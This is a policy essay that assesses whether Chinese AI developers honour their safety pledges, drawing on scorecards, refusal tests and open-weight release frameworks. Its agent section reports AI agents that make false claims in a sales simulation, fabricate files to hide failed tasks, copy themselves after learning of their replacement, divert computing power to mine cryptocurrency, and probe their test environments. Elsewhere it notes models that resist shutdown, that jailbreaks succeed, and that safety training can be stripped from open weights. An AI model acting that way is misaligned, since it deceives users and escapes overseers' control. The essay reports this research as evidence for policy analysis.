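Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A company can train refusals directly, by collecting dangerous questions and rewarding the model for declining them. Loss of control is a different problem because it depends on things like whether a model reports honestly on what it can do and what it has done. In the first release, only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty, and 30% scored below 50.

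Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Risk could have risen even though safeguards were improving two months earlier, if capability grew faster than the safeguards did. But a change in the tests could also explain the jump from rises of 17–50% in a year to severalfold rises, and one would expect such a change in a new version of a platform. Running the same old models through both versions would separate the two explanations. The announcement is also about frontier models in general, so it is not evidence that Chinese developers in particular have got worse.

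### Nine developers on one scale

A scorecard from September 2026 compares companies more directly than Concordia's index does. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) groups public safety tests by the risks relevant to the EU's code of practice on AI, then uses the results to score nine developers, with higher scores being better.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Overall grade | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
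|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 73.5 | B+ | 85.7 |
| OpenAI | US | 67.5 | B | 82.4 |
| xAI | US | 59.6 | C+ | 65.4 |
| Z.ai | China | 59.3 | C+ | 62.8 |
| Google | US | 50.9 | C | 60.9 |
| Alibaba | China | 48.3 | C | 53.6 |
| Meta | US | 33.9 | D+ | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek | China | 31.6 | D | 29.2 |
| Mistral | France | 17.9 | F+ | 9.4 |

The five American companies average 57.1 and the three Chinese ones 46.4, a gap of about 11 points. But two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are nearly 28 points apart. At least on these tests, the specific Chinese company that built a model is a better guide to its score than the company's nationality. Z.ai scored higher than Google, and Alibaba higher than Meta.

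The content of the tests matters here. Some consist of direct requests for help causing chemical or biological harm. Another poses questions about hazardous knowledge and counts correct answers against the model. In one of the tests for loss of control, the model chooses between set answers about whether it wants power, resources or survival. A model can learn the right answer without behaving any differently when it has a job to do and access to a computer.

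### What the models refuse

Z.ai received a C+, but SaferAI, a French non-profit, evaluated the company's GLM-5.2 in 2026 and reported that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or biology tasks that testers gave it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put the model's capabilities only a few months behind those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had called the same model's safeguards and security mixed, a more favourable assessment than SaferAI's.

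The results may not conflict. An outright request for a chemical weapon is easy to recognise, but a task from an offensive evaluation can look like ordinary technical work, so a model may refuse the first and carry out the second. If that explains the difference, Z.ai has taught its models to refuse the requests that sound worst, and SaferAI's result is the more useful one, because a competent attacker would avoid such wording. The results may also differ because the scorecard reflects other versions of GLM.

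Zero refusals do not by themselves contradict Z.ai's promises. Under the Seoul commitments, Z.ai promised to keep risk below thresholds that it sets, and a model that refuses nothing could still be below them if its help is of little use. But Z.ai can only make that argument if it can show what GLM-5.2 is capable of, so without refusals to limit the risk, its case depends entirely on capability tests.

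Mint reported in 2026 that researchers had got Moonshot's Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, and that Moonshot was conducting a review. Instructions alone do not give someone a working weapon, and checking whether they are correct is harder than obtaining them. Still, regular testing should catch such content, and Moonshot says it tests regularly. The company has signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments, so it has fallen short only of its own statements. By late October, Concordia AI reported that Kimi had curbed cyber offence.

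Some of the least favorable results come from a Chinese government body. In July 2025, CAICT, the industry ministry's testing body, graded 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China reported the details. Plain-language requests that required no expertise produced functional attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models blocked fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to bypass their safeguards and resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

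CAICT published most of these results without naming the models, as ChinAI noted. Readers therefore can't compare a model's grade with what its developer said about it, which is the comparison that matters most here. But because only four models did better than medium risk, at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. Readers can infer much less about Z.ai and DeepSeek. At least two of their six models combined must have received those ratings, but outsiders can't tell which company made them.

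CAICT also reported that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200% under attempts to provoke it, but again did not name the model. It did name DeepSeek's R1 in a finding about content. In a joint test with Ant Group, it found that 6% of R1's reasoning involved sensitive categories.

That difference matches the priorities CAICT describes in its November 2025 report on AI *anquan*. CAICT observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. It ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, seemed unlikely in the near term. Concordia was surprised that the report didn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks. A good grade from CAICT is therefore evidence about code and content, but almost no evidence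 about risks from pathogens.

Refusal rates can also make models look more dangerous than they are. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and two other Chinese institutions tested seven frontier models on more realistic hacking tasks, with several connected machines and working defences. The models managed some simple tasks, did much worse on complex ones, and never got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that the models of 2025 weren't yet a significant threat. Given what Concordia reported in July 2026, that conclusion isn't a reliable guide to Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

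### How the agents behave

Refusal tests check how a model responds to a user with harmful aims. An agent can also cause trouble for a user with ordinary aims, and the evidence on Chinese models grew most in this area in 2026.

Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, including university papers and company technical reports, and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. It reported on 29 September 2026 that at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 had found agents running on Chinese models deceiving people, copying themselves or pushing at the boundaries of their environment. It found no evidence that any of these agents had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

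Researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and elsewhere put AI agents into a simulated contest for customer contracts. They told each agent what its product could do and what the customer wanted, then asked it to bid. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did so in 84%. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points after the agents had a chance to learn from earlier rounds. A 20-point rise from 84% or 88% would exceed 100%, so either the session percentages come from after the learning or the rise refers to some other measure. American models in the same test produced similar results.

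Salesmanship is a slightly odd thing to test, since people also exaggerate to win contracts. A study of 11 agents by researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology is harder to dismiss. The researchers gave the agents tasks with broken tools or missing files. Agents built on both Chinese and American models covered up the problem, sometimes by simulating results or fabricating files. The researchers told Reuters that this differed from models' familiar tendency to invent facts, because the agents already had information showing that the task had failed.

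Fudan University researchers reported in March 2025 that an agent running on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had copied itself to another computing environment, without being told to, after coming across information that it was about to be replaced. An agent called ROME, from a team linked to Alibaba, connected from an Alibaba cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, also without instructions. Security systems detected the activity. ROME deserves more attention than the laboratory cases because the researchers weren't trying to provoke such behavior.

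The 20 studies don't show how often the agents misbehave, because Reuters was looking for bad behaviour and many of the experiments were designed to produce it. Some of the agents were built by outside researchers on a Chinese model, not by Chinese companies. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that these were the same warning signs American labs are seeing, but in less capable systems, and that they were not particularly dangerous at current levels. He expects the misbehaviour to become more competent as the agents do. That may happen soon, since officials at China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind its leading American rivals.

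The agent results are less damning to the companies' claims than the refusal results. Mint reports that DeepSeek's guidance on agents recommends restricting their permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring human approval for significant operations. That is sensible advice for a system one doesn't entirely trust, and it fits these findings well. Alibaba lists human oversight among its principles, and in the ROME case the safeguards around the agent did work. However, the results contradict any general assurance that the models themselves are reliable.

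### Signs of improvement

Fangcun AI, a Chinese AI safety company, published an assessment of DeepSeek 4.1 in November 2026. According to Global Times, the assessment found that the model was substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and that it approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. It also found cases in which the model put finishing the task ahead of its operating restrictions.

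Fangcun sells safety services, so it benefits from both parts of that verdict, since praise keeps developers friendly and remaining problems keep them in need of help. Its chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, used the interview to argue that training alone can't make AI safe and that models need outside monitoring while they run. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, was careful to say that the assessment hadn't identified problems specific to DeepSeek. The article in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, gives no scores, so a reader can't tell how large "substantial" is or which closed models DeepSeek caught up with.

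This is weak evidence on its own, but it gains some weight because better evidence agrees with it. Concordia's first release showed DeepSeek's misuse risks falling after an early spike, and its report for early 2026 found the same split between better safeguards against misuse and no progress on control. DeepSeek itself described agents that tried to get around its access controls. Together, these three sources, which have different interests, describe a company that is getting better at refusals but hasn't solved the problem of agents that ignore limits.

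DeepSeek still has a D on the overall scorecard from September. That grade may reflect older versions, which people still use and can keep using for as long as they want because the weights are open.

### Is being level with America the right test?

Many of these results compare Chinese models with American ones, and a recurring defence is that American models did the same. *Red Lines*, published by CNAS in June 2026, rejects this comparison and argues for measuring risk in absolute terms. It reasons that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system could run a better one. CNAS also thinks rankings make for bad policy, because they encourage complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks.

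This is a good argument, and it applies beyond national security. If GLM-5.2 will help with any offensive task, its rank among the world's models matters little to the target. Yet one of the most striking numbers in *Red Lines* is a comparison. CNAS cites CAISI's finding from September 2025 that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That ratio doesn't show how often the agents followed them. A rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 8% to 96% are both twelvefold, but only the second would make an agent unusable. The finding also predates DeepSeek's V3.2 and everything after it.

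CNAS looks beyond safety to military, cognitive and economic risks, and counts deepening ideological alignment with the Party as one of the dangers. It concludes that the most significant risks come from the political system that produces the models. Its concern is therefore only partly about whether developers keep their promises on safety, and it would still worry about a Chinese model that refused every question about weapons.

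It also criticizes Western researchers for fixating on American systems and giving Chinese developers a "free pass". That criticism applied more to the US government than to researchers. The Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months late, and CNAS wants future ones within 72 hours of release. Meanwhile, Chinese universities, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia had been testing the same models and publishing some rather unfavorable results.

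### What happens once the weights are out

When someone uses GLM through Z.ai's own service, every request goes through computers that Z.ai controls. The company can check who the user is, screen questions and answers, look for suspicious patterns over several weeks and close the account. A downloaded copy runs on the user's machine without these safeguards, but it still has the safety training, which is part of the weights.

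Tse and colleagues report that users can undo a model's safety training with a small amount of further training, and that customising a model for innocent purposes can weaken its safeguards by accident. One skilled person can also remove the safety training and share the altered model with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The developer can't see this happening, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

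The largest models need a lot of computing power to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This somewhat reduces the concern about lone amateurs, but not about well-funded criminal groups.

Testing a model through the company's website can make it look safer than it is, because the website adds filters that the downloaded version lacks. Testing the weights directly is better, but it still measures only what happens when a user gives up after a refusal. Tse and colleagues want developers to test the worst case instead, by measuring how much dangerous help a determined and well-funded user could get after modifying the model. By that standard, the gap between GLM-5.2 and an open model that refuses 80% of harmful requests is much smaller than it looks, because the difference matters for casual misuse but hardly at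 all for a serious attacker.

Tse and colleagues conclude from this that developers have to do their safety work before release. They consider filtering hazardous material out of the training data one of the most durable defences, because a user can't easily draw out knowledge that the model never had. The defence is incomplete, since a user can still give the finished model dangerous documents. Outsiders can check whether a developer has filtered the data. The knowledge test on the September scorecard, which counts correct answers against the model, comes much closer to doing so than counting refusals does.

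Concordia doesn't think any of this is conclusive evidence against open release. It and its co-authors at Z.ai argue that open weights let outside researchers audit a model, let defenders run it on their own systems, help speakers of neglected languages and keep the technology from being concentrated in a few firms. The auditing benefit is real, since much of the evidence in this section depends on access to open weights. Li of Fangcun made the same point in explaining why closed models are harder to examine.

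Tse and colleagues therefore sort models into zones. In the green zone, a developer can release the weights in full if the risk would stay acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards. In the yellow zone, it should restrict or stage the release, and in the red zone, it should suspend it. They would set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a developer that gives up control of who uses a model has less room for error. Models well behind the frontier would need only light measures, because they add little to what is already available. Their example of a staged release is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai gave the model first to vetted security partners, then widened access through its own service, and offered it as a free download only after safety evaluations.

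Z.ai's release is presented as the model of good practice, but three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai. This doesn't make the framework's ideas wrong, but two of them are convenient for a company that gives away its model weights.

The framework allows the same model to be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient the "receiving society" is. But there is no single receiving society for a file that anyone can download. If a country with poor cyber defences can't safely absorb a model, it still gets the model on the same day as everyone else. Following this reasoning would mean setting the threshold for the least prepared country, which would make it very strict.

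The framework also leaves loss of control out of its list of risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. It commits to adding the risk if such evidence appears. The Fudan experiment gives some reason to wonder whether open release does make it worse, because an agent running on downloaded weights may have access to the files it would need to copy itself, whereas a closed model's weights stay on its developer's servers. The developer of a downloaded model also can't monitor it the way Alibaba's security systems monitored ROME.

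Beijing has so far allowed developers to release open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* concludes that officials found the risks of letting anyone download DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, and points to what China gains when people around the world build on its technology. One of those models refused nothing in SaferAI's test. The policy may tighten. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* expects that China may sort open models into tiers and regulate them accordingly. Someone would then have to assign each model to a tier before release, and its refusal rate would be a poor basis for that decision.

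## Are the safety pledges sincere, or do they signal compliance?

Outsiders can't see whether a company means what it signs, so they can only ask whether an insincere company would have acted differently. A signature alone is poor evidence of sincerity, because an insincere company could sign too.

A pledge is evidence of sincerity to the extent that insincere companies would be reluctant to sign it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of sincere companies would sign the AIIA commitments if invited, and that 90% of insincere ones would too, because signing does them no harm and it's awkward to refuse a body with ties to the industry ministry. Someone who thought a company was 50% likely to be sincere would raise that to only 51% after seeing it sign. Now suppose the pledge obliged companies to hold back dangerous models, and that 60% of sincere companies and 20% of insincere ones would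 sign. A signature would then raise the estimate from 50% to 75%.

### What each explanation predicts

| Is the pledge... | If the company means it | If it is compliance signalling |
|---|---|---|
| specific? | It names risks, tests and thresholds | Almost any conduct would satisfy it |
| costly? | The company gives up staff time, speed or revenue | The company gives up little beyond a signature |
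| checkable? | Outsiders get results, dates or access | Outsiders get the company's own description |
| more than regulators ask? | It covers weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control | It repeats duties the company already has |
| followed by changed conduct? | Signatories start doing things that others don't | Signatories carry on as before |

Both explanations can be partly true of the same company. A developer that sells to hospitals has a commercial reason to test whether its model gives dangerous medical advice, and its staff may also care about the patients. A pledge can please a ministry and still be sincere. The last row of the table matters most because it covers whether companies' conduct changed to match their pledges.

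Vague wording is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks, because companies everywhere avoid making promises that others could hold them to. Companies outside China also fall short of their pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues used a detailed rubric to score companies' publicly disclosed behaviour against the eight commitments they made to the White House in 2023. Scores varied widely, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%.

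### The case for convergence

In January 2025, a month after Chinese companies signed the AIIA commitments, Singer made the best-known case for taking them seriously. He found that much of their content matched the Seoul commitments. Under both, companies promise to have experts attack their models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety. They also promise to research the risks of large models and to use the most capable ones on global problems. Some of the language is identical, and Singer concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly.

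The Chinese text includes some promises that the Seoul text omits or covers in less detail. Signatories promise to encrypt the data they handle for customers, watch for data poisoning (deliberate corruption of training data), hire people to try to break into their systems, and decide in advance who is responsible when something goes wrong. These promises are fairly concrete and protect the companies and their customers, but they wouldn't stop a company from releasing anything.

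The open-source clause commits signatories to "appropriate safety measures" when they release a model openly, but it lets each company decide what is appropriate. Singer points out that open models are where Chinese developers compete best abroad. A strict version of the clause would have been expensive for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The Chinese pledge omits the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. It has no thresholds for intolerable risk and no promise to stop if a model crosses one. Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary at the time, had stressed that companies from China and the UAE made this promise, agreeing not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't sufficiently mitigate, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had agreed to it.

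Singer thinks most companies signed a domestic pledge instead of the foreign one because policy ideas need traceable Chinese roots to be legitimate in China. For this reason, China often launches its own version of an international idea before joining the international version. In 2023 it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first international AI safety summit. If the companies are following the same pattern, the AIIA commitments would be a step towards joining the Seoul commitments.

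Singer's interpretation could be tested at the Paris summit in February 2025, which Singer saw as a chance for more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments. Only MiniMax and 01.AI did so. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek, the companies that mattered most to Singer's argument, signed only the domestic commitments.

The wording of the pledge also gives some support to the signalling explanation. The preamble to the China AI Industry Alliance's English text describes such commitments as key to earning the trust of the global community. In the bilingual text of the July 2025 revision, which Secrss reprinted, the English has "the trust of the international community" where the Chinese has 社会信任, which means the trust of society. This could be a loose translation, or the drafters may have wanted foreigners to know the pledge was for them. Wanting foreigners' trust is compatible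 with deserving it, but foreigners are one of the audiences that compliance signalling is meant to please.

A more basic limit of Singer's comparison is who wrote the commitments. CAICT's *Research Report on AI Safety Governance* (2026) states that CAICT itself drafted them, through the industry alliance. Their similarity to the Seoul text is therefore good evidence that officials and researchers at CAICT had read that text and liked most of it, but weak evidence about DeepSeek or Tencent, which may have done no more than sign. CAICT's role also makes it hard to argue that signing went beyond what the authorities wanted, since CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry and asked for the signatures.

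### What the Party wants from safety

Alex Colville of the China Media Project answered Singer in July 2025. He argues that *anquan* and red-teaming have a political meaning, and that the Party's goals leave companies little freedom to set their own aims. He also considers parts of the official idea of safety unsafe in themselves.

A set of sample test questions lends some support to the last point. One of the main bodies behind the regulator's standards helped write the questions, and their promoters marketed them as a supplement to those standards. Some test whether a model answers that advocating human rights can threaten state power, that an artwork can count as terrorism or extremism, and that bad international press can be a national security risk.

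Colville links this to catastrophic risk by citing Benjamin Hilton, an AI safety strategist who counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to shape public opinion among such risks. On that view, a company that fully meets the Chinese standard adds to one of the dangers that safety work is supposed to reduce. This is a serious objection to treating *anquan* and "safety" as the same goal, but it doesn't show whether a company that censors its chatbot also tests whether the chatbot will help users with pathogens. Colville accepts that Chinese companies have their own internal benchmarks, which vary.

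Zhipu shows how easily a company can combine political obedience with work on AI safety. Colville got a response from its GLM-4.5 model saying there was no such thing as a "democratization process" in Taiwan. Zhipu also signed the safety pledge at Seoul and regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety. Companies must be politically obedient to do business in China, so their obedience is poor evidence about what else they want.

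A July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group found that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements, according to the *Digital Rights Report* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the advocacy group Human Rights in China. The standards treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a content security risk and call for restricting or removing such content before publication.

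HRIC ran its own small test on Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model avoided questions about Xi Jinping and about 4 June 1989, and suggested changing the subject, but gave a detailed assessment of Donald Trump. Moonshot never signed the AIIA commitments, so they can't have caused this behaviour. HRIC's bulletin also cites a test by Meta's Oversight Board of ten leading models, some from outside China. They refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14% of those involving more permissive ones. So a refusal to criticise Beijing doesn't prove that a Chinese standard caused it, though the contrast between Xi and Trump makes that the likely explanation for Kimi.

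The standards study therefore supports Colville's view of the second AIIA commitment, on testing. A company's promise of *anquan* testing is more likely to cover political content when the country's *anquan* standards are becoming more political. The study has no bearing on the promises about encryption or break-in tests.

In December 2025 the China Media Project's newsletter, Lingua Sinica, turned from words to incentives, arguing that Beijing sees AI above all as a way to raise China's standing. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI listed international status first among the benefits, ahead of security and economic growth. It has also set a target of 70% AI penetration into the economy and society within two years. When the central government sets targets like that, local governments and companies tend to pursue them and neglect the rules, as they did with environmental rules during the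 boom of the 1990s and 2000s.

The newsletter's example is Hello, a bike-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025 and planned to have 70,000 on the road by 2027. One of its founders said in September that safety was a priority. Later that year, one of its test cars ran over two pedestrians in Hunan, even though China already had several standards for self-driving vehicles. The example illustrates well how a company can put a deadline ahead of its stated aim, but it's weak evidence about AI developers, because one crash in another industry doesn't show that anyone broke a rule, let alone that Alibaba would.

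The newsletter's own tests are better evidence. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max produced detailed instructions for making explosives and poisons in response to a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had fixed that vulnerability long before, and it closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. Alibaba had promised a year earlier to have experts attack its models before release, and such an old trick is the sort of thing they would try first. Either they didn't try it, or they found the vulnerability and Alibaba released the model anyway. The first possibility fits Colville's suspicion that red-teaming in China often means working through a list of questions.

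His argument about Party control also gives some reason for optimism. If the Party can make every developer test for political content, it can also make them test for weapons risks. Under this kind of control, companies can be expected to take safety about as seriously as the leadership does, and to define it the same way.

### Who is pushing for frontier safety?

The people trying to change the leadership's mind mostly don't work for AI companies. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. The association launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit, and its leaders present it as China's equivalent of the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United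 States.

A small group of well-connected scholars and former officials led the effort. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, became the association's public champion. These people raised alarms in public before there was an institute that could benefit, which is decent evidence that they are sincere.

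Singer and colleagues are much more cautious about the government, which they think backed the association mainly to get a seat in global discussions of AI. The association's name suggests the same motive. It again gives safety more prominence for foreign readers, putting "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

The association can't check on the companies. In mid-2025 it had no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Britain's institute had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Some of the association's members do test models, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but they were already doing so before the association existed. Their tests range from whether a model damages China's image to whether it could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals,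 and Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests sometimes unclear.

The document that the association presented in Paris called for early warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, and for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. These proposals are much closer to the Seoul commitments than anything in the AIIA pledge. But when members of the same association issued the revised company commitments in July 2025, they did not add thresholds. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, noted that the new passage on frontier risks does not define those risks.

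In February the experts had asked governments for thresholds, but in July they put their association's name to company commitments that had none. There may be an innocent reason, since a voluntary text needs companies to accept it and a partial promise may have seemed better than none. The experts' concern seems real, but the company commitments did not reflect it.

Before the Shanghai conference, Singer and colleagues called it an early test of the association's influence. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would engage with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. The results were modest, and the main concrete one was the revised pledge. According to Concordia AI, the conference devoted one of its main sessions to AI safety for the first time, and the head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, warned explicitly about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological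 and nuclear weapons. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, publicly confirmed that the association had government support. Going by the official summary, Premier Li Qiang's speech contained little new on safety.

Writing in AI Frontiers that October, Karson Elmgren, Singer and Oliver Guest saw real progress in the testing done by Shanghai AI Lab and others, but warned against mistaking it for a high level of concern or action. They thought the association had so far taken little substantive action and that frontier safety came second to economic growth. They named compliance with the pledges as one of the main things to watch.

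Nine months earlier, Singer had written about a surprising consensus. He hadn't exactly changed his mind, because the first article was about what companies had promised and the later one was about what anyone had done. But the later article leaves Carnegie and the China Media Project closer than their exchange suggests, since both think conduct is what matters. They still disagree about the shared wording, which Singer sees as a foundation and Colville sees largely as a misunderstanding.

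### What the companies reported in July 2025

The October article also stated that DeepSeek and some other key companies were conspicuously absent from the "second round" of commitments, meaning the July 2025 revision. A reader objected that this second round was only a follow-up work plan, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the first round.

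The reader is wrong about the work plan. The July text consists of seven commitments in the same form as the originals. But the objection about signatures looks right. The text Secrss printed attributes the launch of the commitments to the association's members and has no list of companies.

The only list of signatories is for the original pledge. In July 2025, Concordia AI found that the official website had added five companies to the first 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of general-purpose models, and Moonshot and StepFun were still missing. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so it seems that no company had left, including DeepSeek. It's therefore misleading to call DeepSeek absent from the second round, when there's no sign that any other company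 signed it.

CAICT's record also confirms that in July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the six original commitments. The report doesn't name the companies. If all 18 were signatories, only four of the 22 signatories disclosed nothing, and at least 13 of the original 17 took part. DeepSeek was probably among the 18, as the reader claimed, but the report doesn't show this.

So most signatories did do something when asked, but what they produced was thin. They had about four months, since CAICT had started collecting the material in March. The practices cover safety team structure, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI, which is usually generous to Chinese initiatives, described the published versions as brief, relatively generic summaries that gave no detailed insight into any company's work.

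The 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the six commitments, or about 2.4 per company. If each had disclosed one practice per commitment, there would have been 108. Unless companies shared practices, the average signatory reported on fewer than half of its promises.

Nobody seems to have checked the companies' reports. When the revised commitments came out, CAICT announced it would promote them through disclosure and testing. Six months later, its report still described testing as something the industry could do in future to verify companies' disclosures. Even if CAICT did check them, it would have a stake in the result, since it wrote the pledge, recruits the signatories, collects their reports and publishes the totals. It also thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help with the January report.

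For everyday risks, CAICT could draw on plenty of Chinese examples in that report. Alibaba has set out compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. Tencent has built a tool that scans about 30 kinds of AI software components for vulnerabilities. China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on AI risk. But to show how a company should set limits for frontier risks, CAICT used OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and its examples of tests for deceptive behaviour came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Western research groups.

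CAICT had the Chinese companies' reports and every reason to make the companies look good, so if a signatory had told it about a threshold for weapons risk or a test for deception, it would probably have mentioned it. This is an argument from silence, and a company might have asked CAICT to keep such work confidential. But CAICT's report also discusses models that resist shutdown and models that behave better when they notice a test, so CAICT clearly considers such tests worth doing.

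The report also acknowledges that in large companies AI safety usually belongs to one business department, and that a small department struggles to change what a large group does. A company could therefore keep its promise to set up a safety team without giving that team much power over what the company releases.

### Scoring the commitments

| AIIA commitment | Specific? | Costly? | Checkable? | More than regulators ask? | Changed conduct? |
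|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety team, risk baselines, open-source safeguards | Partly | A little | Hardly | Partly | Brief reports only |
| 2. Testing and red-teaming before release | Partly | Somewhat | Hardly | Unclear | Unclear |
| 3. Data security | Yes | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly | Unknown |
| 4. Infrastructure security | Yes | Somewhat | Hardly | Hardly | Unknown |
| 5. Transparency | Partly | A little | Yes | Partly | A little |
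| 6. Frontier safety research | Hardly | A little | Partly | Yes | Yes, but among non-signatories too |

The first commitment scores badly mainly because the company writes its own baselines and needn't publish them. A company can easily announce a safety team, but outsiders will struggle to judge it, as ByteDance's reported data and safety department shows. The open-source clause is the best part, because no law requires it and a company would have to give something up to follow it sincerely. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows what the clause could mean in practice. However, Z.ai had also released GLM-5.2, which refused none of SaferAI's offensive tasks, and the clause is so loose that both releases arguably comply.

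The second commitment goes well beyond the law if testers ask about pathogens and cyberattacks, but adds almost nothing if they work through the regulator's question bank. The pledge calls for testing reasoning ability and performance in fields such as education and finance, which doesn't fit either case especially well. Alibaba's trouble with an old jailbreak suggests that the testing wasn't very thorough, whatever it covered.

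The third and fourth commitments are the most specific and probably the most sincere, because a company has to protect its own data and servers anyway. They have little bearing on catastrophic risk. The fourth covers the systems on which a company deploys its models, so DeepSeek did not break it when its agents brought down internal systems and reached websites the company had blocked during training and testing.

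SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of Chinese releases. This low figure shows how little the fifth commitment requires on transparency, and it doesn't prove that any company broke it. The commitment covers information about governance measures, a model's capabilities and limits, and potential risks, but not test results. A company can meet it with a few paragraphs in a user agreement.

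The sixth commitment is the vaguest, but later conduct matches it best. In 2024 the signatories promised to study uncontrollable elements in AI agents and share what they found. In 2026 Alibaba and DeepSeek published frank accounts of agents that cheated, looked for ways out of their test environments or forged instructions. The pledge is probably not why they did so, because Moonshot and Xiaomi published similar admissions without having signed anything, while MiniMax, which had signed, disclosed less than any of them. The July 2025 revision had also dropped the passage about agents a year before most of these papers appeared. It is more likely that everyone building agents in 2026 ran into the same problem and some companies chose to write about it.

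The seventh commitment, added in the revision, is to take part in international dialogue and share good practice. No company is on record as having signed it. It is the easiest commitment to keep, since going to conferences is pleasant and good for business.

The AIIA pledge looks more like compliance signalling than a binding statement of aims. It requires little, nobody checks whether signatories follow it, and it's hard to find anything they do because they signed. But a company that cared a great deal about catastrophic risk would have signed as readily as one that didn't care at all, so a company's signature isn't evidence of its motives and can't be held against it.

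The Seoul commitments are a fairer test, though only two of the nine developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, signed them. The text is specific about thresholds, and a company that kept the promise to hold back a dangerous model could lose a lot of money. Z.ai and MiniMax therefore risked their reputations more than Alibaba or DeepSeek did. It isn't clear that either signatory has kept the commitments. MiniMax has no known safety framework, and the evidence that Z.ai has one rests on a disputed FLI entry. The same FLI table lists the extent of implementation as unclear for two of the five American signatories, so signing guarantees little in either country.

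The strongest evidence of sincerity is that some companies took steps no pledge required. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an assessment that DeepSeek couldn't edit, and Z.ai delayed the free download of GLM-5.3 until after safety evaluations. Both steps had downsides for the companies, and outsiders could check them. Commercial motives could also explain them, because foreign customers want reassurance and Z.ai's early access went to security partners, but a company that only wanted to look compliant had much easier ways to do it.

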